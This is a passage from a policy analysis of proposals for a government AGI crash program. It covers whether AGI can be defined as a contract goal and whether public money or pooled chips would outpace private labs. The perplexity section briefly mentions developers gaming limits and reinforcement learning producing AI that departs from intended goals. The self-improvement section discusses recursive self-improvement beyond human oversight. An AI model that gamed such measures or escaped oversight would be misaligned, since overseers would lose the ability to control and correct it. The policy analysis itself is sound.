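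The arguments against racing are weaker when applied to nationalization. A government that took over the AI companies to beat China would face every danger that Katzke and Futerman describe. If it took over the companies to slow them down, and China could verify this, China would have much less reason for sabotage. The officials in charge would still hold a great deal of power, and Americans would have to trust them not to restart the race.

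## Whether AGI is something that can be delivered

The managers of a crash program need a clear goal so they can divide up the work, judge the contractors and decide when to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI does not give them one. Their objection applies to the commission's plan and to any state takeover meant to reach AGI first. It does not apply to a rescue like the one Schneier and Sanders propose, because Congress could run OpenAI as a public service without defining AGI.

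### What made the bomb a workable goal

In "AGI is not a milestone", a 2025 essay on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor describe two properties that made the atomic bomb a sensible goal. One is observability, since nobody who saw the explosion in New Mexico could doubt that the work had succeeded. The other is immediate impact. The bomb contributed to a quick end to the war and changed relations between the great powers for decades.

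Narayanan and Kapoor think no level of AI ability has special significance, so nobody could identify the day on which AGI arrived. Even if everyone agreed to call some system AGI, they think little would change right away, because businesses and public agencies would still have to build products around it and learn to use them. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give policymakers no reason to do anything differently.

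Observability and immediate impact matter to a crash program for different reasons. Managers need observability to run the program. Immediate impact justifies the expense of hurrying, since there is little sense in spending billions to get something two years early if it will take twenty years to have much effect. Apollo's goal was highly observable but had much less immediate impact. President Kennedy wanted to land a man on the moon and bring him back safely before the end of the 1960s, and television viewers could see whether that happened. The landing had little practical effect, although it impressed other countries, which was much of what Kennedy wanted.

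The bomb also had a quick impact because the government that ordered it was its only user. The Army had to modify some bombers and train their crews, but it did not need thousands of firms to reorganize. Most uses of AI are not like this, though some military ones might be.

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, add the condition that researchers must already have broken the problem into parts. In 1932, they argue, the US government could have spent 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935. Physicists had not yet identified the separate problems, such as enrichment and metallurgy, that engineers could work on at the same time, but by 1942 they had. Levin and Maas call the period when money can buy rapid progress a "runway", and in 2020 they thought AI had probably not reached it.

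In 2020, Levin and Maas listed signs that would show AI research had become the kind of work that money speeds up. For example, researchers would know how much improvement to expect from more computing power and data, and AI companies would attract far more money. At the time, no AI lab had even a few billion dollars a year. Several companies now spend many times that, and developers can forecast a good deal about a model before they train it, so a supporter of a crash program can argue that AI research has reached that point. But Levin and Maas also wanted a goal as clear as exploding a bomb or landing on the moon, and AI researchers are not obviously closer to one than they were in 2020.

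### Three kinds of definition

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they describe a system's impact on the world, its internal workings or its behavior in tests.

OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is based on impact. Narayanan and Kapoor find impact-based definitions potentially very useful, because a system that met one would unquestionably matter. But OpenAI's definition describes the economy as much as the system. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. They think society should not and will not allow this, so improving the system alone would not enable it to do the whole job.

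In a contract, this would mean a company could build what the government had asked for and still fail because hospitals or regulators had not changed their rules. The government would also have to wait for businesses to adopt the system before it knew whether to pay. It could shorten the wait by trying the system in its own agencies, which employ accountants, lawyers, engineers and doctors. That would be a fair test of the system in those jobs, but federal offices are a small sample of the economy.

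Definitions of AGI based on internal workings depend on whether a system understands cause and effect, plans, or learns new skills as people do. Nobody can observe these qualities directly, so researchers have tested behavior instead, most famously with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers always end up building systems that pass such tests without having the humanlike qualities the tests were meant to detect. A government would have little reason to pay for these qualities anyway, because an AI that was superhuman in some ways and worse than a toddler in others could still transform whole industries.

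Definitions of AGI based on test results are the most common, and they are the easiest to put in a contract because the company and the government can both run the test. But a company with money at stake will work toward the test. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) write that high scores can mislead because test questions leak into the training data, developers tune their models to one benchmark, and real work is more varied than the benchmark. They also think talk of AGI creates an "illusion of consensus", in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word.

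The remaining option is to trust people to recognize AGI when they see it. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said that he had seen AGI, while others thought the improvement was marginal. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points to similar claims in December 2025 and February 2026, when other serious people still thought AGI was at least a decade away. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The differences among them hardly mattered while AI was far from all of them, but today's systems have such uneven abilities that they satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others.

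### An acceptance test for the commission's definition

A buyer uses an acceptance test to decide whether a contractor has delivered. The commission wanted AI that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". To test for that, a panel could list tasks from every field of mental work, pick 300 at random and keep them secret. For each task, it would recruit leading experts and give them the same time and tools as the AI. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which came from the AI, and the government would pay if the AI did better on all 300.

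This would be a stricter test than most published benchmarks, but its first problem is that nobody has a list of every cognitive task, so the panel would have to decide what counts as one. If it counted each branch of mathematics as a separate task but all of diplomacy as one, the test would be much easier for a system that was strong in mathematics.

A perfect score would also not prove that an AI could do every task better than people. An AI that failed at 1% of the tasks on the list would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 random ones (0.99 to the power of 300). If it failed at 0.5%, its chance would be about 22%. On a list of a million tasks, a 0.5% failure rate would mean 5,000 failures.

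Many important tasks take too long to test. The judges could compare two legal briefs in an afternoon, but they would have to wait years to find out whether an AI or a person had chosen the better drug to develop. If they left such work out, they would be testing for something much narrower than the commission described.

The pass mark may be the worst problem. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet do some useful mental work, such as managing a vending machine profitably. Under the commission's wording, an AI that could design a new weapon but lost money on vending machines would fail. The government would presumably want that AI, so officials would be tempted to lower the pass mark to 95%, or to the best available system's score. The company would want the money and the officials would want a success, so neither would have much reason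 to object.

Supporters of a crash program can answer that governments fund a lot of research without a test for completion, by covering a contractor's costs and reviewing its progress. Narayanan and Kapoor's own priorities, wider adoption and resilience, have no end point either. But Congress can weigh a steady program against other uses of the money every year. That is harder with a crash program, whose supporters want Congress to accept waste now on the grounds that the goal is close.

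The strongest reply to the argument about observability is probably that a vague boundary doesn't rule out clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs make a beard, yet people recognize beards. An AI that ran every laboratory in the country better than its staff would unmistakably be AGI under any definition. But this reply helps only once such a system exists. While the program was running, its managers still could not say how much more money it needed. People who worry about losing control of AI would also want to stop well before the result was that clear.

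### The clause in the Microsoft agreement

According to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*, Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 agreement let OpenAI's board declare on its own that the company had achieved AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. The companies avoided the problem of defining AGI by leaving the decision to the side that would gain from declaring it achieved.

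OpenAI and Microsoft later tried to limit OpenAI's discretion over when to declare AGI. The Information reported in 2024 that they had tied AGI to systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits, and in October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. On April 27, 2026, they replaced the AGI clause with a fixed date in 2032.

Sam Altman has called AGI "not a super-useful term", and his account of it has changed. At the launch of GPT-5 he told reporters that AGI would arrive when AI could learn continuously, a requirement he had apparently not stressed before, according to Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*.

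The end of the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is good evidence that AGI makes a poor contract term. The two rich companies tried using a board's judgment, a financial threshold and an expert panel to decide when AGI had been reached, then settled on fixed dates instead. This isn't conclusive, because they were renegotiating many other things at the same time. They also had opposite interests, since Microsoft stood to lose from a declaration of AGI and would have challenged a doubtful one. In a crash program, both the agency and its contractor would benefit from announcing success, so a vague definition would cause fewer disputes but make a false claim of success more likely.

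### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks of AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. He created the ARC-AGI tests, puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for AI models. Memorized knowledge does not help much on these tests, so in principle they are a better target for a contract than an exam.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% on the first version of ARC-AGI in 2024. That December, a test version of o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. In March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which o3 scored only about 3%. Later models did far better on that version too.

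If the government had signed a contract in early 2024 for AI that scored 85% on the first version of ARC, the company would have wanted payment by the end of the year. The two sides could have disputed whether the contract allowed the extra computing power, but few people would have thought that the United States had acquired AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concluded in 2025 that tests like ARC become another benchmark for developers to chase.

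Still, o3's score probably reflected a real improvement at unfamiliar problems, and it came only seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. ARC-AGI is a poor target partly because progress is so fast, and supporters of a crash program have been pointing to that speed. But OpenAI made this progress without a crash program.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a different kind of threshold. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits were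 meant to slow AI down, but a limit, like a goal, has to be a point on a scale that everyone can recognize.

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarizes the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If these were p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the perplexity is their product raised to the power of −1/n. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have 1.

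*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures for 13 OpenAI models, which the company had tested on a fixed sample from its own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A government can measure and pay for this kind of progress.

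Predicting what capabilities a given score would bring is much harder. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although almost three years of progress separate the models.

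Most of that progress came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback. Perplexity, which can also be expressed as pretraining loss, measures only the earlier stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

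Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat with almost no downside, by changing how they train a model so its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of how easy this might be: a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and it would presumably do badly at predicting ordinary text. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing. Kaplan's last objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended.

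A crash program would pay for low perplexity, so a company that wanted to cheat would try to make its loss look better, which it could do through its choice of tokens. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of one quarter. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 4. If the company splits the word into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the word still has a probability of one quarter, but the perplexity is 2. Davidmanheim reports that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity in the same way. The government could prevent this by measuring how well each company's model predicts the same secret text, character by character.

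With that correction, perplexity would be reasonably observable, and harder to cheat on as a goal than as a limit. It would still be the wrong thing to buy, since a contract that rewarded it would have paid more for GPT-4.5 than for o3. An arbitrary threshold can be useful as a limit, as with speed limits, but a government needs a better reason to spend billions reaching one. The proposal is incomplete even as a limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

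### Narrower goals

The best response for advocates of a Manhattan Project or nationalization is to replace the word AGI with a goal they can check. Toner suggests that people who expect AI to change the world suddenly should name the milestone that would cause the change. She offers several, including fully automated AI research. She does not propose a crash program for any of them, but following her advice would improve the case for such a program.

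Results are easiest to observe in mathematics. As natlikethat notes, AI now solves mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and a developer can have the proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This is a better acceptance test than the Trinity test in New Mexico, because anyone with a computer can repeat it. But most proofs have little immediate effect outside mathematics, and there is rarely a national reason to rush them.

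A cure for a particular cancer would matter to patients at once, and doctors could confirm it in a trial. But natlikethat, drawing on the physician Emilia Javorsky, argues that a lack of intelligence is not the main obstacle to such cures. Most treatments that work in mice fail in people, and trials need human patients and years of observation. A crash program in AI would do little to speed up those trials, which are the slowest step.

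Military and intelligence goals do better on both counts. The government could pay for a system that stops 95 of 100 attacking drones in a field trial, or one that recovers a message encrypted with a named cipher. Either result would be obvious, and it would have an impact fairly soon because the government would be the user. A cyber goal is realistic too, since Anthropic and OpenAI told the government in 2026 that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography. Defensive goals are harder to check, because a contractor can prove that it found a flaw in the power grid's software but not that it found every flaw.

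Some of these goals could justify urgent spending if an enemy posed a pressing threat and lack of money was holding the work back. Each would need its own evidence, and the result would be a drone defense program or a code-breaking program, which the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies already know how to run. None would require AI that surpasses people at every task. The advocates can meet the objection this way, but they would be proposing something other than what the commission recommended.

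Fully automated AI research is the only candidate as ambitious as the commission's goal. Partial automation is hard to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research is done by AI. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher at OpenAI had reached a record in August, while people still set the priorities and judged the results. But that record does not show how far the company is from needing no researchers. The evaluation group METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

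Full automation of AI research would be easier to recognize. The government could give an AI system a fixed amount of computing power and six months to build a new model without human help, and give a team of leading researchers the same computing power and ordinary tools. The contractor would pass if the AI's model beat the researchers' model on secret tests. One trial could mislead, because some research succeeds by luck, but the government could repeat it.

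Whether passing a test for AGI would have an immediate impact depends on the dispute about AI self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, and they note that self-improvement and AGI could each arrive without the other. People who expect superintelligence to follow quickly would see self-improvement as the most important result a program could deliver.

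The same people have the most reason to fear testing whether an AI could do all the research, because the government would have to let it build a more capable successor with nobody supervising. Kaplan, whose company is one of the likeliest contractors, wrote in December that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight." Officials could let supervisors watch and halt the trial, but if the supervisors made research decisions, the trial would no longer show full automation. The case for a crash program toward this goal therefore requires both a clear finishing line and good evidence that people could control a system that reached it. Altman and Brockman proposed their limits because they do not think developers should go ahead without that evidence.

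## Whether a government program could outspend or out-staff private developers

Even with a goal that officials could check, a crash program would be worth its cost only if it moved faster than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would on their own. Jordan Schneider implied that it would not when he joked that a few trillion dollars of global capitalism had already handled AGI. The government can certainly borrow more than any company. But it could spend the money on buying new chips, combining the chips that companies already have, or hiring its own researchers, and its prospects differ a good deal among these options.

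### The Manhattan Project and Apollo as shares of GDP

Berg and Ho (2025) scaled past government programs to the current US economy in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year, equivalent to about $122 billion in July 2025. NASA's budget at the height of Apollo took 0.8%, equivalent to about $244 billion.

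GDP has grown since then. It was $32.563 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), from the Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that current-dollar GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter, which implies a level of about $33.06 trillion. At that level, the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP is worth about $132 billion a year and Apollo's about $264 billion.

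Share of GDP is probably a fairer way to compare the Manhattan Project with private spending today than dollars adjusted for inflation, because the American economy was much smaller in the 1940s and people who call for a new Manhattan Project usually mean a similar national effort. The project looks much smaller in dollars. It cost perhaps $34 billion in total in today's money, and Amazon alone spent more than twice that on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026.

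### Private spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is about 2.2% of GDP, more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak share and nearly three times Apollo's. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also includes SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, and puts the total at up to $828 billion. By comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense.

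These totals cover more than AI. Amazon's includes warehouses, for example, and only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter went to its cloud division. Some of the data centers are also outside the United States. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Juniewicz (2026) estimated that American investment in AI data centers, hardware and networks alone was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or around $255 billion a year. In *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, Klein (2026) calculated that all capital spending by the four companies and Oracle in the same quarter equaled about 2% of GDP.

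The 0.8% is an estimate because the national accounts have no category for AI. Epoch AI took the share of GDP that went to computers from 2015 to 2022, projected it forward, and attributed everything above that trend to AI. It then added data center construction and its own estimate for networking equipment. This method could count some ordinary office computers as AI, or miss some AI spending if companies have cut back on other computers. Economists at the Federal Reserve also find it hard to say how much AI investment adds to growth, partly because so much of the equipment is imported, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Still, even the narrower figure suggests that private AI spending in early 2026 matched Apollo's peak share of GDP and was twice the Manhattan Project's.

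Some of the AI developers' figures cover one year and others cover decades, so they are easy to misread. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of commitments in November, mostly for computing, up from roughly $800 billion when it first filed to sell shares in October. That is nearly seven times the Manhattan Project's peak year, but the payments run until 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments outside the total. Google's parent,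 Alphabet, has $924 billion of purchase commitments, also spread over several years.

Adding Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending to the cloud companies' totals would count some of the same costs twice. The two developers rent most of their computing power, and their payments help cover the cost of data centers that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have already counted.

Federal budgets for AI are much smaller. The Genesis Mission's commitments of just over $5 billion are less than 4% of one year's spending at the Manhattan Project's share. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, but most of that was for drones and other unmanned vehicles. In 2021 a national commission on AI proposed that civilian agencies spend $32 billion a year on AI research by 2026, and a bipartisan group of senators endorsed the figure in 2024. Even that target was a quarter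 of the Manhattan Project's share.

| Spending | Amount | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's peak share at 2026 GDP | $264 billion | One year | 0.8% |
| Manhattan Project's peak share at 2026 GDP | $132 billion | One year | 0.4% |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 2026 | 2.2% |
| AI investment within the United States | About $255 billion | First quarter of 2026, annual rate | 0.8% |
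| Anthropic's commitments falling due | $70.7 billion | 12 months from October 2026 | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | $50 billion | 2026 | 0.15% |
| Pentagon request for AI and autonomy | $13.4 billion | Fiscal year 2026 | 0.04% |
| Genesis Mission commitments | Over $5 billion | Announced July 2026 | 0.02% |

### What extra money would buy

The United States could afford either program. An extra $132 billion a year is about an eighth of the defense budget and would raise annual borrowing by 0.4% of GDP if Congress raised no taxes. It is also two thirds of the whole federal research portfolio, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion, so Congress would struggle to pay for the program by cutting other research.

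But the money would make less difference than its size suggests. A program at the Manhattan Project's share would add about 18% to what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft already invest. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, an increase of about $270 billion. A program on Apollo's scale would therefore add about as much as one year's growth in their spending.

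Higher prices would also use up some of the money. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, which suggests that data centers and chips are scarcer than cash. The hourly price of using an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A government that entered this market with $132 billion would be bidding against the companies it wanted to help or, with a DX rating, having its orders filled before theirs.

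The case for public money would be stronger if private money were running out, and there are some signs that it is. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after paying for investments, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year before, and that only Microsoft's was positive in the third quarter. On October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors were worried about AI spending.

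On the other hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing to sell shares, the company held $131 billion when it filed. That is almost exactly a year of spending at the Manhattan Project's share. In an August 2026 study of Anthropic, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the company's growth.

At present, a crash program that only added money would probably speed up AI by a few months. It would matter more if private investment collapsed, but it would cost much more because the government would be replacing that investment. Just keeping the four companies' investment at its 2026 level would cost 2.2% of GDP every year.

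### Epoch AI's estimate, step by step

Besides comparing budgets, Berg and Ho estimated the largest training run an American project could carry out by the end of 2027, assuming the government started the project, pooled private computing power and had ample money and political support. They measured the run in operations, the additions and multiplications that computers perform while training a model. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

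Their first calculation starts from Apollo's share, $244 billion a year for three years. They set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers use as a common unit of computing power, could do about 22 billion operations per second for each dollar of its price. They expected each year's chips to do 30% more per dollar than the last, so the three years' purchases would be worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times the first year's. The hardware could then perform this many operations per second:

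0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 22 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10²²

At full speed, the chips would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations in a 100-day training run (8.64 million seconds). Berg and Ho assumed that the chips would average 40% of full speed, but that developers could double this by using less precise arithmetic. The result is 80% of the full-speed total, or 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. With the Manhattan Project's share instead of Apollo's, it would be half as large.

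The second calculation uses no government money. From Nvidia's sales, Berg and Ho estimated that the United States already had AI hardware worth $99 billion after depreciation. If sales kept growing on trend, Americans would buy about $230 billion more each year on average. By the end of 2027 the country would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Berg and Ho thought these could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, but with the first calculation's allowances for speed and precision, the total is about 1.9 × 10²⁹.

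Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, lies between the two results. It is about 500 times the compute xAI had used to train Grok 3, the largest training run known at the time, and about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

The two calculations match, which is a reason to doubt that public money would make much difference. Companies were already on course to buy almost as much hardware as a program on the scale of Apollo would. Developers had been making their largest training runs four or five times bigger each year. At that rate, the largest run at the end of 2027 would be 50 to 100 times the size of Grok 3's even without the project. The project would make it roughly another five to ten times bigger, mainly by using every company's chips to train one model.

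Berg and Ho also concluded that electricity would not hold the project back for a while. An H100's share of a server draws 1,275 watts, or about 1,400 with cooling. They multiplied this by the same 40% and expected later chips to use roughly half as much power for the same work, which brought the figure down to about 275 watts. For 27 million chips that makes 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 but less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that American companies planned to install in 2027. New plants might cost only about $8 billion.

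The 40% factor is doubtful here because a chip running at 40% of its top speed usually still draws most of its power, and a data center needs enough power for its heaviest load. Without that factor, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts, twice the gas capacity planned for 2027. For comparison, OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 1,100 watts each. At that rate, 27 million would need 30 gigawatts, or about 15 if newer chips halved the power used. The project could still get that much power by spreading the work over many sites, but not by building one huge plant next to one huge data center.

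Berg and Ho also suggested that the government could requisition power from existing plants under the Defense Production Act, although the act no longer allows requisitions. They acknowledged other weaknesses. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, might prompt a project but would cut off its chip supply. Developers also need time for smaller trial runs before a large one, which is perhaps part of the reason GPT-4.5 took longer and more effort than OpenAI expected. Scaling up by a factor of hundreds in two and a half years would leave little time for those trials.

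### Progress since the estimate

By the end of 2026 the chips were arriving at least as fast as Berg and Ho expected. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has kept growing by about 2.5 times a year, and that Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If the world total tripled again in 2026, it would be around 60 million, and the United States would need less than half of that to have passed 27 million a year early.

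But the chips are spread over many sites. Epoch AI projected in June that SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July, about 4% of 27 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still described it as the world's largest in November. The largest site planned for the start of 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have the equivalent of 3.7 million. Nobody is building a single site large enough to make a project on this scale simple, and the record power capacity of one site doubles only every ten months.

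Training runs have fallen furthest behind the estimate. In mid-2026 the largest run Epoch AI knew of was for Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. There may well have been larger ones, since companies have become secretive about their models. But 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 400 times Grok 4's figure. Developers would reach it around spring 2029 if their largest runs grew fivefold a year, or in late 2029 if they grew fourfold. A project that met the 2027 deadline would then still be one or two years ahead.

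The value of being ahead in this way is less clear. Companies could have used more of their new chips for giant training runs, but they seem to have preferred to use them for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Perhaps no company could bear the risk of one enormous run, in which case a government project could do something valuable that the market would not. Or the companies may have found better uses for the chips, in which case the project would reach a milestone that its own experts no longer cared much about.

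### Combining the chips that already exist

Berg and Ho find in a footnote that merging the country's AI computing power would make the largest project four to five times bigger, even if the government built no new power plants and the project divided its chips between experiments and training as companies do now. Merging would have this effect if the biggest company has between a fifth and a quarter of all the chips. A supporter of a crash program can therefore accept that the state will not outspend the companies and reply that it doesn't need to, because it could combine their chips.

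Epoch AI's more recent figures suggest that the size of the gain depends on which developers the government merges. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably at least 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together used very roughly 15% of the world's operating total, or about 2.4 million. Merging all five would give the project about 5.7 million, about 3.4 times what OpenAI had.

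A government that took every AI chip in the world would have more than nine times OpenAI's total, but no government could do that, and most of the chips are used for other things. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to choose what people see on Instagram. The factor of four to five fits better if one counts Google as the largest holder, since it owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, although it rents out much of that or uses it for other things.

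The largest training runs grow by four or five times a year, so a gain of 4.5 times is worth about a year, as Berg and Ho concluded, and a gain of 3.4 times is worth nine to eleven months. The project would get this gain only once, because it would have no other developers left to merge. After that, it would grow no faster than the supply of chips.

The gain would take time because the five developers use different kinds of chips. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia's, Google designs its own, and Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's as well as Nvidia's. Engineers can write software that runs on all of them, but training a single model across different chips in different states is hard. A merged project would probably start by running more experiments at once, and only later train a much larger model.

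"Without new money" also needs some qualification, because the chips are earning money. Anthropic alone had revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the project took over the chips that serve customers, someone would have to cover the payments on them, and leaving those chips alone would give the project fewer to combine.

The government could rent the chips instead of seizing them. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion in 2025 on computing power averaging roughly 1 million H100 equivalents. At that price, renting the computing power the other four developers had at the end of 2025 would cost about $60 billion a year. Their fleets have grown a lot since then and prices have risen, so the 2027 cost would be considerably higher, though perhaps still within Apollo's share of GDP.

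Private companies have begun to combine computing power too. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's AI computing power and kept growing a third faster than the industry, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. In that case, a government that waited would gain less from merging the developers, because the two companies would already hold much of the computing power.

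Pooling computing power is nonetheless the strongest answer to the objection that the state has nothing to add. It could put a single project most of a year ahead of where any company would be, which extra money probably could not do in the current market. But the commission did not ask for it. Competing companies would have to agree to hand over their most valuable resource, or the government would need a new law to force them, so this version of the program is much closer to nationalization than to a large contract.

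### Pay and numbers

A merged project would also need the people who know how to use the chips. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in one quarter of 2026, or $107,000 per worker each month (Kabir 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That works out to about 5,300 employees at almost $1.3 million each per year. This cost to the company probably includes shares as well as salaries, and it differs greatly between a recruiter and a leading researcher. According to Epoch AI, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025 and took soup to some of them in person.

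Most federal civil servants cannot earn more than about $197,000 a year, less than a sixth of Anthropic's average cost per employee. Special rules allow higher salaries for a small number of posts, but these are still in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. In December 2025 the administration announced the US Tech Force, which was to bring about 1,000 engineers into government for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. A young programmer might accept that salary for the experience, but a senior researcher at OpenAI seems unlikely to.

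Competitive pay would cost much less than the chips. A project with 1,000 researchers at $5 million each would spend $5 billion a year on pay, about 4% of what the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be today. If the federal government can't match private pay, that is because of rules that Congress could change. Changing them would be politically awkward, since the researchers would earn more than ten times the president's $400,000 salary, but Congress has exempted agencies from the ordinary pay scale before.

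The government already avoids most of this problem by using contractors. The staff at Los Alamos work for a private organization that runs the laboratory for the Energy Department, so civil service pay scales do not apply to them. The commission's plan to work through contracts would also exempt OpenAI's or Google's researchers from those scales.

When the government reimburses a contractor's costs, however, the law limits how much of any one employee's pay it will cover. The limit in 2025 was $671,000. Agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers, or the company can pay the rest itself. The limit does not matter under a fixed-price contract, but a fixed price requires a specified result, so a program to build AGI would be more likely to reimburse costs and face disputes over salaries.

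### Clearances and citizenship

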